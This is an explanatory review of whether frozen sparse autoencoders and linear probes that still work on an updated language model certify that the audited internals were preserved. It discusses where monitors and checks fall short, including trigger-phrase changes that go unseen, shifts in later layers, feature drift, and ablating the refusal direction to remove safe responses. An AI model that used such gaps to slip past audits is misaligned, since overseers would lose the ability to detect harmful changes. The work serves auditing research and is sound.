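# Can the successful transfer of sparse autoencoders and probes certify that a model update preserved audited internals?

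## What does it mean to reuse an interpretability tool as a check on an updated model?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a language model computes between its input and its output. Its tools take measurements inside the network, and researchers fit most of them to the numbers that one version of one model produces. Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model, compress it, or replace it with a successor trained from it. Whoever inspected the earlier version then has to ask how much of the inspection still holds.

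An auditor has access to version 1 of a chat model. She trains a sparse autoencoder on it, works out what several hundred of its features represent, and finds nothing alarming. She also trains a probe that flags harmful requests. Then the developer ships version 2, a fine-tune of version 1. To avoid starting over, the auditor runs both tools, unchanged, on version 2. The autoencoder reconstructs version 2's internal states about as well as it did version 1's, and the probe still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Can she conclude that the internals she audited are still there?

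### What the tools read

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running sum is the residual stream. Its values at a given layer and token are called activations, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them for each token at each layer. Below, $x$ stands for the vector of activations at one layer and token.

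An artifact, in what follows, is any interpretability tool fitted to one version of a model. The most expensive of them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, define it by two functions, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

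The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, and the function $\sigma$ sets almost all of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of the few columns of $W_{dec}$ whose numbers survived. Each column is a direction in activation space, and the hope is that it stands for something a person can name. This is what people mean by a feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

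where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts active features, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. Nothing in this objective refers to what the later layers do with $x$.

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of the input from the activations $x$. Its score is $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a learned weight vector and $b$ a learned offset. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trains a probe for harmful requests on 450 prompts from XSTest, a test suite that contains both dangerous questions and innocent ones with the same alarming words (killing a person, killing a Python process). Tsatsos points out that the score of such a probe depends only on the part of $x$ that lies along $w$. The activations can therefore move any distance at right angles to $w$ without changing the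 score.

Unlike the other two tools, which only read the model's activations, a steering vector changes them. It is a direction $v$ that the researcher adds to the activations $x$ while the model runs, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, to push the output towards or away from some trait. Researchers commonly compute $v$ by subtracting the mean activation over one set of inputs from the mean over another.

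The updates range from light compression to long retraining. A common one in this literature is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the old weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, so that the new matrix is $W + BA$. Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension $r$, the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable parameters, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the original.

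### The scores

There are two usual ways to grade an SAE. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares its squared error with that of a lazy alternative that always guesses the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than the average. FVU says nothing about whether the missing part mattered to the model. Loss recovered tries to get at that. The tester replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, lets the model carry on, and measures how well it still predicts the next token:

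$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{0} - L_{SAE}}{L_{0} - L_{model}}$$

Here $L_{model}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $L_{SAE}$ is the loss with reconstructions in place, and $L_{0}$ is the loss when the tester deletes the activations. If the three are 2.0, 2.1 and 12, the SAE recovers 99% of the loss. This scale makes residual-stream SAEs look good because deleting the residual stream raises the loss so much that the denominator becomes huge. Lieberum and colleagues instead report the difference $L_{SAE} - L_{model}$, which is 0.1 in this made-up case and is less likely to make an SAE look better than it is.

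For probes the standard score is the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so an update that raised every score by the same amount would not change it, even though an alarm with a fixed threshold would go off more often.

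A steering vector has no agreed score of this kind, but the natural one is how much it changes behaviour at a fixed strength $\alpha$.

### The transfer check as a procedure

With these pieces, the auditor's shortcut takes four steps.

1. Freeze the artifact, including any constants that came with it. Tsatsos, for instance, carries over the means and standard deviations that his probe used to rescale the old model's activations.
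2. Run both versions on the same inputs, none of which went into fitting the artifact, and record activations at the same layer and token position.
3. Score the artifact on each version.
4. Pass the update if the score has fallen by less than a tolerance $\tau$ chosen beforehand.

For an artifact $A$ and a score $S$ where higher is better, version 2 passes if $S(A, M_1) - S(A, M_2) < \tau$. The sign of the difference flips for FVU, where lower is better.

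Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, formalizes this for frozen probes, which are not refit after the update. He reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, scores the probe on the same held-out set before and after the update, and counts a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a "big drop". Before the main experiment, he fixed this threshold and two others. A probe must start at 0.75 or better to be counted, and one that ends below 0.70 has failed outright. A probe that falls from 0.99 to 0.93 therefore has a big drop even though it stays well above the 0.70 floor. The 0.05 tolerance is still loose near the top of the scale, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 passes even though the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 1% to 5%.

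For this check, Duan requires the update to keep the architecture and the tokenizer interface, so that layer 12 of the old model corresponds to layer 12 of the new one. A fine-tune normally meets this requirement, but the check has no clear meaning for a new model trained from scratch, which doesn't meet it.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains why to freeze the tool rather than adapt it with a little extra training: if the SAE stays fixed, any change in its output must come from the model. Training a new SAE would add another problem, because different random seeds can produce different feature dictionaries even for a single model (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). The auditor's notes on feature 4,071 in the old dictionary would be useless for feature 4,071 in the new one.

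Two papers use variants of this check. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies a frozen SAE to successive generations of a model that trains on its own output. It compares each generation with a twin trained for equally long on real text, to separate the effect of synthetic data from the shift in activations that any continued training causes. The twin is a better baseline than version 1, but an auditor will seldom have one. A baseline in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the SAE's features instead of its reconstruction score. It runs a small frozen SAE, with 256 features, on the same 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint. It then uses how far the feature values have moved since the start to predict emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning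 on a narrow harmful task.

### The case for it

The best practical argument for reuse is that it saves compute, and for SAEs this argument is strong. Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. The project used over a fifth of the compute that went into training GPT-3 and wrote about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Its reconstruction scores come from 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, around 2 million tokens in all, and need no labels. Checking an old SAE therefore takes roughly a two-thousandth of the data used to train even those with the smallest training sets. The 2024 post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, by Kissane and three co-authors, noted early on that SAEs look much more useful if people can reuse them or adapt them with little compute. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With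 Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and transfers SAE weights from small models to larger ones to save compute.

Reuse saves less work for probes. Labels that describe the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, remain valid when the model changes. Tsatsos argues that a new probe for every successor means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting again, but his own experiments refit a probe on each successor with the same 450 prompts. Reuse saves more work when the labels depend on what the model does, such as whether it lied or refused, because a new probe would then require someone to label the new model's behaviour.

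The second argument concerns what fine-tuning does to a network. Two studies from 2024 shaped the common view. Jain and colleagues trained models on simple synthetic tasks and found that fine-tuning put a thin layer on top of existing capabilities rather than rebuilding them. Prakash and colleagues traced how a model keeps track of which object has which attribute, and found that the same components did this job before and after fine-tuning, only more strongly afterward. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, draws on both studies and concludes that current fine-tuning methods mostly make shallow edits to existing representations and circuits. Lieberum and colleagues similarly guess that fine-tuning a model for chat re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

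An SAE has thousands of directions, all fixed before version 2 existed. If the update had scrambled the model's representations, those directions would be very unlikely to reconstruct the new activations well. A good reconstruction score is therefore real evidence against scrambling.

An auditor has more reason to worry about a small, targeted change than about scrambling, and the same survey explains why. If harmlessness training is itself a shallow edit, someone may be able to undo it easily, and the survey cites experiments in which further fine-tuning did so. Evidence that fine-tuning changes little inside a model is therefore poor evidence that the changes are unimportant. The 2024 studies also covered fairly light fine-tuning. Tsatsos suspects that distillation, which trains a model on hundreds of thousands of long outputs from a stronger one, is a heavier intervention. He also notes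 that a successor may keep most of a representation without keeping it closely enough for a fixed linear classifier to work.

### Has anyone proposed it as certification?

Apparently, no one has explicitly claimed that successfully transferring an interpretability tool certifies that a model update preserved the audited internals. This is tentative, because most of the relevant papers date from 2026 and are scattered across several subfields that don't always cite one another. The most closely related papers all use the transferred tool for something less than certification.

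Duan comes closest to describing the practice. He writes of an "implicit contract" that the representation a probe reads will stay stable through updates, and he treats this contract as something to test. He advises rechecking the monitors after every fine-tune. He applies the phrase "triage, not certification" to a separate model that predicts which probes will go stale, and he says this model must not replace re-measurement. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) observes that teams often train activation monitors once and keep them fixed while the model changes, which is evidence that the contract is common. Tsatsos says that auditors can reuse base-model probes within the families he tested. He reports similar observed accuracy and expressly does not claim to have shown equivalence.

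Other papers propose using interpretability tools to detect drift. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, recommends fitting a probe to the base model, running the base and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary inputs, and looking for groups of inputs on which the probe's readings of the two models diverge. Human testers would then attack those areas first. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that SAEs could give early warning of unexpected misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that developers compute a new direction for each fine-tune, the mean activation after fine-tuning minus the mean before, and test whether removing it suppresses the bad behaviour. This method fits a new tool to the pair of models, so it is closer to model diffing, the direct comparison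 of two versions, than to transfer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) surveys several internal monitors of this sort and treats them as complements to behavioural tests.

Researchers already study certificates for model updates. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) bases them on statistical bounds computed on a held-out audit set. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want certifications to lapse when a model changes materially, but acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on what should trigger a new review. An easy-to-run pass-or-fail test on internals would fill that gap, which is presumably why the idea is tempting.

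Gupte and colleagues treat the progressive failure of a fixed SAE as evidence of drift. This inference is sound, because the SAE would have kept working if nothing inside the model had changed. Certification would need a different inference, from the tool's success to the absence of change, and that does not follow from the first.

### Five things "preserved" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that an auditor who says the internals "were preserved" could be making any of five claims, each with its own test.

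| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The activations are similar | Distance or angle between the two versions' activation vectors on the same inputs |
| The old tool still reads them | The transfer check |
| The same features fire on the same inputs | Comparing $f(x)$ between versions, feature by feature |
| Those features have the same causal effect | Changing one feature in both versions and comparing what happens to the output |
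| Behaviour is the same | Comparing the outputs |

Of the items on the list, the transfer check measures only the tool's continued success. Loss recovered is a partial exception because it is computed by running the reconstruction through the later layers. It therefore reflects some causal effect, but only that of the whole reconstruction, averaged over a lot of text.

An interpretability tool can keep working on an updated model even when the activations it reads are no longer very similar to the original model's. Tsatsos found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in successor models, while the old probe's AUC hardly changed. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can stay fairly good while its features fire in new patterns, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift.

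Causal effect is the easiest to lose without noticing. Suppose the developer fine-tunes only the layers above the one that the auditor's tools read. For any given input, the activations at that layer are identical in both versions. FVU and AUC therefore can't change, and the update passes no matter how differently the upper layers use those activations.

Fetterman describes something similar in a real model. He compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model built on the same Llama base, at spotting malicious PowerShell scripts. When one command was replaced with its standard abbreviation, the security model called four out of four malicious scripts benign, while Llama called none of them benign. The attention heads that normally carry the evidence of malice still responded to the disguised scripts, but later computation in the network reversed the effect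 of that evidence. The security model was slightly more accurate than Llama on ordinary scripts, so a behavioural test on those alone would also have missed the change.

What the auditor must show about version 2 depends on what she certified about version 1. If she only vouched for the harmful-request probe as a monitor, she mostly has to show that it is still accurate on version 2. If she certified that no feature she examined was steering the model towards harm, she made a causal claim and needs causal evidence from version 2.

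## How well do sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model after it has been updated?

Usually quite well, although the answer depends on which score the auditor reads. In 2024 four researchers took pairs of models, each pair made of a base model (trained only to predict text) and the chat model that its developer fine-tuned from it. They trained one SAE on each model and then ran it on the other. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, at layer 16, they got these results:

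| | Base model's SAE | Chat model's own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.85% | 99.01% |
| Variance explained (1 − FVU) | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Active features per token | 126 | 101 |
| Prediction loss with reconstructions in place | 1.80 | 1.78 |

The two SAEs are nearly interchangeable on the measure in the first row. On the measure in the second row, the old SAE leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, about a quarter more than the new SAE's 30.8%.

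The arithmetic explains why the first row hardly moves. The losses are in nats, the unit that comes from taking natural logarithms of probabilities. The chat model's ordinary loss is 1.70, and it rises to 10.37 when the tester deletes the activations at that layer. So for the base SAE:

$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} = 98.85\%$$

Because the denominator is 8.67 nats, an extra 0.1 nats of loss lowers the score by only 1.15 percentage points. The reconstructions would have to add 0.43 nats to bring the score down to 95%. That score still sounds fine, but the model would be badly damaged, typically giving the correct next token about two-thirds of its usual probability.

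The same paper tested Mistral's chat model on its own replies to about 50 instructions. The model predicts its own words easily, with a loss of 0.16. Using the base SAE's reconstructions tripled the loss to 0.49, yet still recovered 97.42% of the loss. Most of the increase comes from using any SAE, since the chat model's own SAE raised the loss to 0.46.

On a smaller model, the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, the two scores gave opposite rankings of the SAEs. The base SAE recovered more of the loss than the chat model's own SAE (97.64% against 95.75%) but explained much less of the variance (59.2% against 76.1%). An auditor who chose the score after seeing the results could therefore justify either conclusion.

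### Where reuse failed

SAEs failed to transfer between the base and chat models of the first version of Gemma 2B. The base SAE recovered about 25% of the chat model's loss and explained −1,499% of the variance, so its squared error was about sixteen times that of always guessing the average. The chat SAE did worse on the base model. It activated 6,928 features per token, compared with 39 for the base model's own SAE, and raised the prediction loss to 98 nats, compared with 12.45 if the activations were deleted altogether. The researchers traced the failure to the weights, which differ far more between these two Gemma models than between other base and chat pairs. The result supports the transfer check in one respect, because it shows that the check can fail clearly after a large enough change.

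The other failure involves tokens excluded from the figures so far. Fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly the marker that opens a text and some newlines, have activations with a far larger norm (length) than the rest, and SAEs couldn't reconstruct these activations across models. When the researchers included these tokens, the variance explained by the base SAE fell from 60.9% to 32.2% on Mistral chat and from 59.2% to −160.2% on Qwen chat. Loss recovered fell much less, to 98.38% and 93.08% respectively. Including or excluding around 0.2% of tokens therefore changes whether the Qwen SAE looks usable by variance explained, so an auditor who excludes them needs a reason other than wanting the update to pass.

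A little more training repairs the problem. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million originally, brought its explained variance to 65.4% with every token included. But the repaired SAE is no longer frozen, so it can't be used for a transfer check.

Participants in an AI safety course ran a similar test on two specialised fine-tunes, a Mistral-7B trained for mathematics and a Gemma 2B trained for Python. On Mistral, the loss added by the SAE rose only from 0.15 to 0.16 nats after the fine-tune, though variance explained fell from 68% to 58%. On Gemma, the added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21 nats. The Gemma model had been through two updates, because its developers started from the chat version and the SAE came from the base version. The average cosine similarity between old and new activations, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.96 for Mistral and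 0.67 for Gemma. Similarity was therefore higher where the added loss changed less, but two models are too few to show that it predicts how well an SAE transfers.

This group also looked at individual features, which most transfer tests skip. They took about 1,000 features per model and compared each one's activations on the same tokens before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, where around a tenth of the features were above 0.8. The Mistral result is probably the best evidence in favour of reuse, because individual features kept their firing patterns and the SAE also kept its score. However, the group used general text and didn't test the mathematics model on mathematics.

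One encouraging result was later withdrawn. A comparison of each feature's direct effect on the output words gave a similarity of 0.95, even in the broken Gemma case. But the feature directions in this comparison came from the frozen SAE and were identical by construction, so the 0.95 showed only that the model's final output matrix had hardly changed.

### Newer models and other kinds of update

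Researchers now routinely reuse SAEs on updated models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how multilingual models represent negation, applies base-model SAEs to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B because nobody has released SAEs for the tuned versions. It cites both SAE releases, which report that reconstruction transfers well. It also offers better evidence than reconstruction, since steering with single features still flipped the tuned models' outputs.

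How well an SAE transfers can depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) covers Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It compares an SAE trained on the base model with one trained the same way on the instruction-tuned model, inserting each into the tuned model. The two behave almost identically except at the deepest layer tested, where their losses differ, so an auditor who checked only a middle layer would have missed the difference.

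Pruning is a different sort of update, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tests Google DeepMind's official SAEs on pruned Gemma models. On Gemma 3 1B, the FVU is 0.011 before pruning. It rises to 0.024 after Wanda, a method that takes into account how strongly each weight's input fires, removes half the weights. It rises to 0.077 after magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest half. The SAE still explains over 92% of the variance after magnitude pruning, but the average number of active features per token falls from 11.4 to 4.5. An FVU tolerance of 0.10 would therefore pass a model that has lost more than half of its usual feature activity.

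### Reconstruction across six model families and sizes

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test than the 2024 group. They used six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each base model at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through its layers. Each SAE had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active on a token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training text.

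Keeping the base model but switching from pre-training text to chat conversations raised the FVU by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model, on the same conversations, added another 2–3%. An auditor who scored version 1 on web pages and version 2 on chat logs would therefore blame the update for deterioration that came mostly from the change in text. The Qwen models showed very little deterioration, which the researchers attribute to the amount of conversation already in Qwen's pre-training data.

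The paper doesn't specify whether these percentages are percentage points or relative increases. If the FVU started at 0.20, a total rise of 7–8 percentage points would take it to about 0.28, while a relative rise of 7–8% would take it to about 0.215. If the largest acceptable rise is 0.05, the update fails on the first reading and passes easily on the second. Adding up the separate rises doesn't show which reading is right, because relative rises of 5% and then 2.5% also compound to between 7% and 8%. Percentage points seem more likely, because the axis on the paper's chart stops at 0.35, so a relative rise of 2–3% would move the values by about 0.01 at most. The two measures can differ widely even when the units are clear. Pruning Gemma 3 with Wanda raised the FVU by 1.3 percentage points, which more than doubled it.

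Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs directly on the chat models, and the transferred SAEs were about 9% worse than these. The chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as much text, so the gap would probably have been wider if they had been fully trained.

### Feature drift

The 2024 group had explained transfer by the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues thought that this couldn't be the whole story and went looking for tokens where the activations were not similar. They ran both models on 10 million identical tokens and kept those where the cosine similarity was below 0.9. Depending on depth, this was 13% to 17% of them for the median model. On these tokens they computed two ratios:

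$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{chat},\, \hat{x}_{chat})}{\text{MSE}(x_{chat},\, x_{base})}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F_{base} \cap F_{chat}|}{|F_{base} \cup F_{chat}|}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and $\hat{x}_{chat}$ is the old SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. $F_{base}$ and $F_{chat}$ are the sets of SAE features active on the same token in the base and chat models.

The explained ratio (ER) compares the SAE's squared error in reconstructing the chat model's activation with the squared distance between the base and chat models' activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. This isn't a very demanding test. If the two activations have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, the squared distance between them is 1, and an ER of 0.7 would allow the SAE to miss 70% of the chat activation's squared length.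 The ratio does show that the SAE picks up something specific to the chat model on those tokens.

The intersection ratio (IR) is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, they share about 18 at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. So on these tokens, a substantially different set of the old dictionary's features is active in the new model. The term "feature drift" is based on this evidence.

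Some of the turnover may be trivial. The ratio counts a feature that slips from 100th place to 101st the same as one that vanishes, and the paper gives no baseline for how much small, meaningless differences would reshuffle the list. A low ratio could also mean that the SAE represents those tokens badly. Galichin and colleagues dismiss this possibility because FVU rises only modestly, but FVU is an average that includes all the tokens where little diverged. The refusal experiment is more convincing because it ties particular features to behaviour.

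### The refusal experiment

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses requests. Removing the direction stops refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Galichin and colleagues asked which features of the old SAE make up this direction at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B.

They computed the direction as the chat model's mean activation on harmful instructions minus its mean on harmless ones. Then they ran the base SAE on both models, ranked its features for each model by how much more they fired on the harmful instructions than on the harmless ones, and kept the top 64. Only 5 features appeared on both lists.

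Next they approximated the refusal direction as closely as each list allowed, using a weighted sum of its features with no negative weights. The approximation from features selected in the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, and the one from features selected in the base model had 0.34. Finally they tested both approximations by intervening on the chat model. On 100 harmful prompts, removing the chat-selected approximation cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, the same as removing the true direction. Removing the base-selected approximation cut it only to about 70%. On 100 harmless prompts, adding the chat-selected approximation produced refusals about half the time, while adding the base-selected one produced them less than 5% of the time.

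Several limitations weaken this result a little. The two models received inputs in different formats, because the base model has no chat template (the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the reply), and this could explain some of the mismatch between the lists. The target direction also came from the chat model, which favours features chosen there. With all 64 features, the base-selected approximation was no closer to the target than the chat-selected one was with 16, and the chat-selected version needed at least 32 to control refusal. The base list may therefore have failed only because it approximated the target less closely. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one small model.

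Even so, this result is a problem for an auditor who treats good reconstruction as evidence of preservation. Suppose that version 1 is the base model, and that she has studied the 64 features that respond most to harmful requests. The SAE reconstructs version 2 acceptably, but 59 of the 64 features that now respond most weren't on her list. Her account of which features matter for harmful requests no longer holds, even though the SAE transferred, and she couldn't detect this from FVU or loss recovered. Tuning a base model into a chat model is a heavy update, and a light fine-tune of an existing chat model might change the list much less.

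She could look at the features directly, since the SAE computes them anyway. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this by running one fixed SAE on successive checkpoints of a model in training. It defines the drift of feature $f$ as the change in its mean activation over a set of examples:

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

where 0 is the starting model and $T$ the last checkpoint. It also tracks the share of examples on which each feature fires. Both are cheap, but a feature that stopped firing on one kind of prompt and started firing equally often and strongly on another would show no drift by either measure. Catching that requires comparing the two versions input by input, as the intersection ratio does.

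### How many features are new?

An SAE trained on the old model can represent the new model's activations only in terms of the old features. If fine-tuning creates new features, the SAE will either miss them or approximate them with a mixture of existing ones. To find out how often fine-tuning creates new features, researchers use a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on both the base model and the chat model at once. Each crosscoder feature $j$ has one activation $f_j$ but two directions, $d_j^{base}$ and $d_j^{chat}$, and the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations using that model's directions. If $d_j^{base}$ shrinks to zero, the feature appears to be exclusive to the chat model.

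Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained two crosscoders, each with 73,728 features, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The first used the then-standard L1 training penalty on the length of each feature's direction in both models. It had 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only. But the L1 penalty can push a feature's base direction to zero even when the base model contains the feature, and it can split one shared feature into a base-only feature and a chat-only one. The researchers therefore measured how well each apparently chat-only feature explained the base model's activations. About two-thirds of the 3,176 were substantially present in the base model.

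The second crosscoder instead allows a fixed number of active features per batch of text (BatchTopK) and does not penalize length. It found 134 chat-only features and 62,373 shared ones, so by that count chat tuning added about 0.2% of the dictionary. For two later-stage updates, a medical fine-tune of Gemma and a reinforcement-learning run on a small reasoning model, no features were exclusive to the updated model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also uses crosscoders and finds that fine-tuning mainly repurposes shared features, though it also suppresses some base-only ones.

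These counts support the idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features, and they help to explain why old SAEs reconstruct new models so well. But the 134 new features, though few, include some that an auditor would want to know about, such as features for harmful requests, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the 134 fire mainly on the markers of the chat template, which ordinary web text doesn't contain, so a reconstruction test on web text would miss them.

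"Shared" is also a loose category, because it only requires a feature's vectors in the two models to have similar lengths. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared features have vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The vectors for the other 39% point at least 26 degrees apart, and a frozen SAE contains only the old direction.

The dictionary may also miss much of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues replaced parts of the base model's activations with the chat model's, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's normal ones. Over full responses, swapping in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct helped slightly more than swapping in the part it captured. On the first nine tokens of a reply, the captured part helped far more.

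The figure of 134 is uncertain in both directions. It could be too high because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat tuning created from an old one that now fires in different contexts. In their L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in almost the same direction, and 60% of these pairs fired mostly in different contexts. This suggests that the crosscoder had labelled some cases of feature drift as new features.

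It could also be too low. Training favors a feature that helps a little in both models over one that helps a lot in only one, so shared features fill the limited slots first. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) makes this criticism and adds a training term in which only non-shared features may explain the difference between the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model in advance. Minder and colleagues had tried to remove the bias by letting each model choose its active features separately. They got more chat-only features, but too many of the extra ones were artifacts. The zeros for the medical and reasoning models could therefore mean that training added nothing new, or that whatever it added was too small to get a slot.

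## Why can reconstruction stay good when the model has changed?

Most of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose an update moves the activation for some token from $x$ to $x + v$. Let $R(x)$ be the SAE's reconstruction of $x$, and let $e = x - R(x)$ be its error before the update. The SAE may follow some of the shift and miss the rest. The missed part is

$$r = v - \big(R(x+v) - R(x)\big)$$

and the error after the update is $e + r$. Putting this into the definition of FVU gives

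$$\text{FVU}_{new} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[e \cdot r] + \mathbb{E}\lVert r \rVert^2}{\text{variance of } (x+v)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the old squared error, the squared length of the part of the change that the SAE missed, and a cross term that is positive when the missed part tends to point the same way as the existing errors. If every token shifts by the same $v$, the denominator doesn't change, because the mean also shifts by $v$.

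Suppose a layer's total variance is 100 and the SAE's squared error is 20, so FVU is 0.20. The update adds a shift of squared length 1.

| What happens to the shift | Squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| It affects every token and the SAE misses all of it | 21 | 0.21 |
| It affects every token and the dictionary can express it | 20 | 0.20 |
| It affects one token in a thousand and the SAE misses it | 20.001 | about 0.20001 |

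In the rows where the SAE misses the shift, we assume that $v$ is at right angles to the average error, which makes the cross term zero. This is reasonable on text like the SAE's training data, because training adjusts the decoder's offset $b_{dec}$ until the average error is close to zero. On other text the cross term can be positive or negative, and if it is negative, an update could even lower the FVU.

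With a tolerance of 0.05, a shift that affects every token and that the SAE misses completely fails the check only if its length exceeds about 2.2 (a squared length of 5). A typical activation, by comparison, lies 10 from the mean. If the shift affects only one token in a thousand, its length must exceed about 82, partly because the shift also increases the variance in the denominator.

### Four blind spots

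Reconstruction can stay good when a change is small relative to the total variance of the activations. The activations at one layer encode the topic, the grammar, the position in the text and everything else the model represents there, and FVU weights all of this by squared size. Whether a request is harmful may account for a tiny share of the total, even if it matters a lot to the auditor.

The change can also lie within the dictionary, as in feature drift. If version 2 responds to a dangerous chemistry question with the features that version 1 used for homework, the SAE can still reconstruct the new activation well. This means that a better dictionary makes a weaker test, because an SAE that could reconstruct any activation would give an FVU of zero after every update, including one that scrambled the model. A good score is evidence only to the extent that the SAE would have reconstructed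 other plausible activations badly.

Some changes occur only on inputs that the auditor didn't test. For example, a fine-tune might alter the activations only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. If no test prompt contains that phrase, $v$ is zero on every token she measures. More test data helps only if it includes the phrase, and even then averaging over the other tokens dilutes the effect.

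Finally, the change may be in later layers or in the weights that take the activations as input, neither of which affects the SAE's reconstruction error. Loss recovered does depend on those layers, but all three losses used to compute it come from version 2. It therefore tests whether the reconstruction is good enough for version 2's later layers, which could be doing something quite different from version 1's.

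### Why a small shift can change the output

The later layers don't weight directions by how much variance they carry. For a small shift, the change in the output is roughly

$$g(x + v) - g(x) \approx J v$$

where $g$ stands for the rest of the network and the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each output to each coordinate of $x$. Some directions pass through $J$ almost without effect, while $J$ greatly amplifies others. Suppose the model's preference for complying over refusing, measured in log-odds, is $u \cdot x$ for some vector $u$ of length 5. A shift of length 1 along $u$ multiplies the odds of complying by $e^5$, or about 148. A shift of the same length at right angles to $u$ leaves the odds alone. If the SAE misses both, they raise the FVU in the worked example by the same 0.01.

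Real models have such directions, including the single direction that controls refusal in chat models. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by holding the size of the reconstruction error fixed and varying what the error destroys. The paper starts from a proof that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same sparsity while preserving different information. For example, suppose two inputs have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One reconstruction inflates the first input's 1 to 1.5, and the other inflates the second input's 1 by the same amount. Both have a squared error of 0.25, but each distorts a readout that the other leaves intact.

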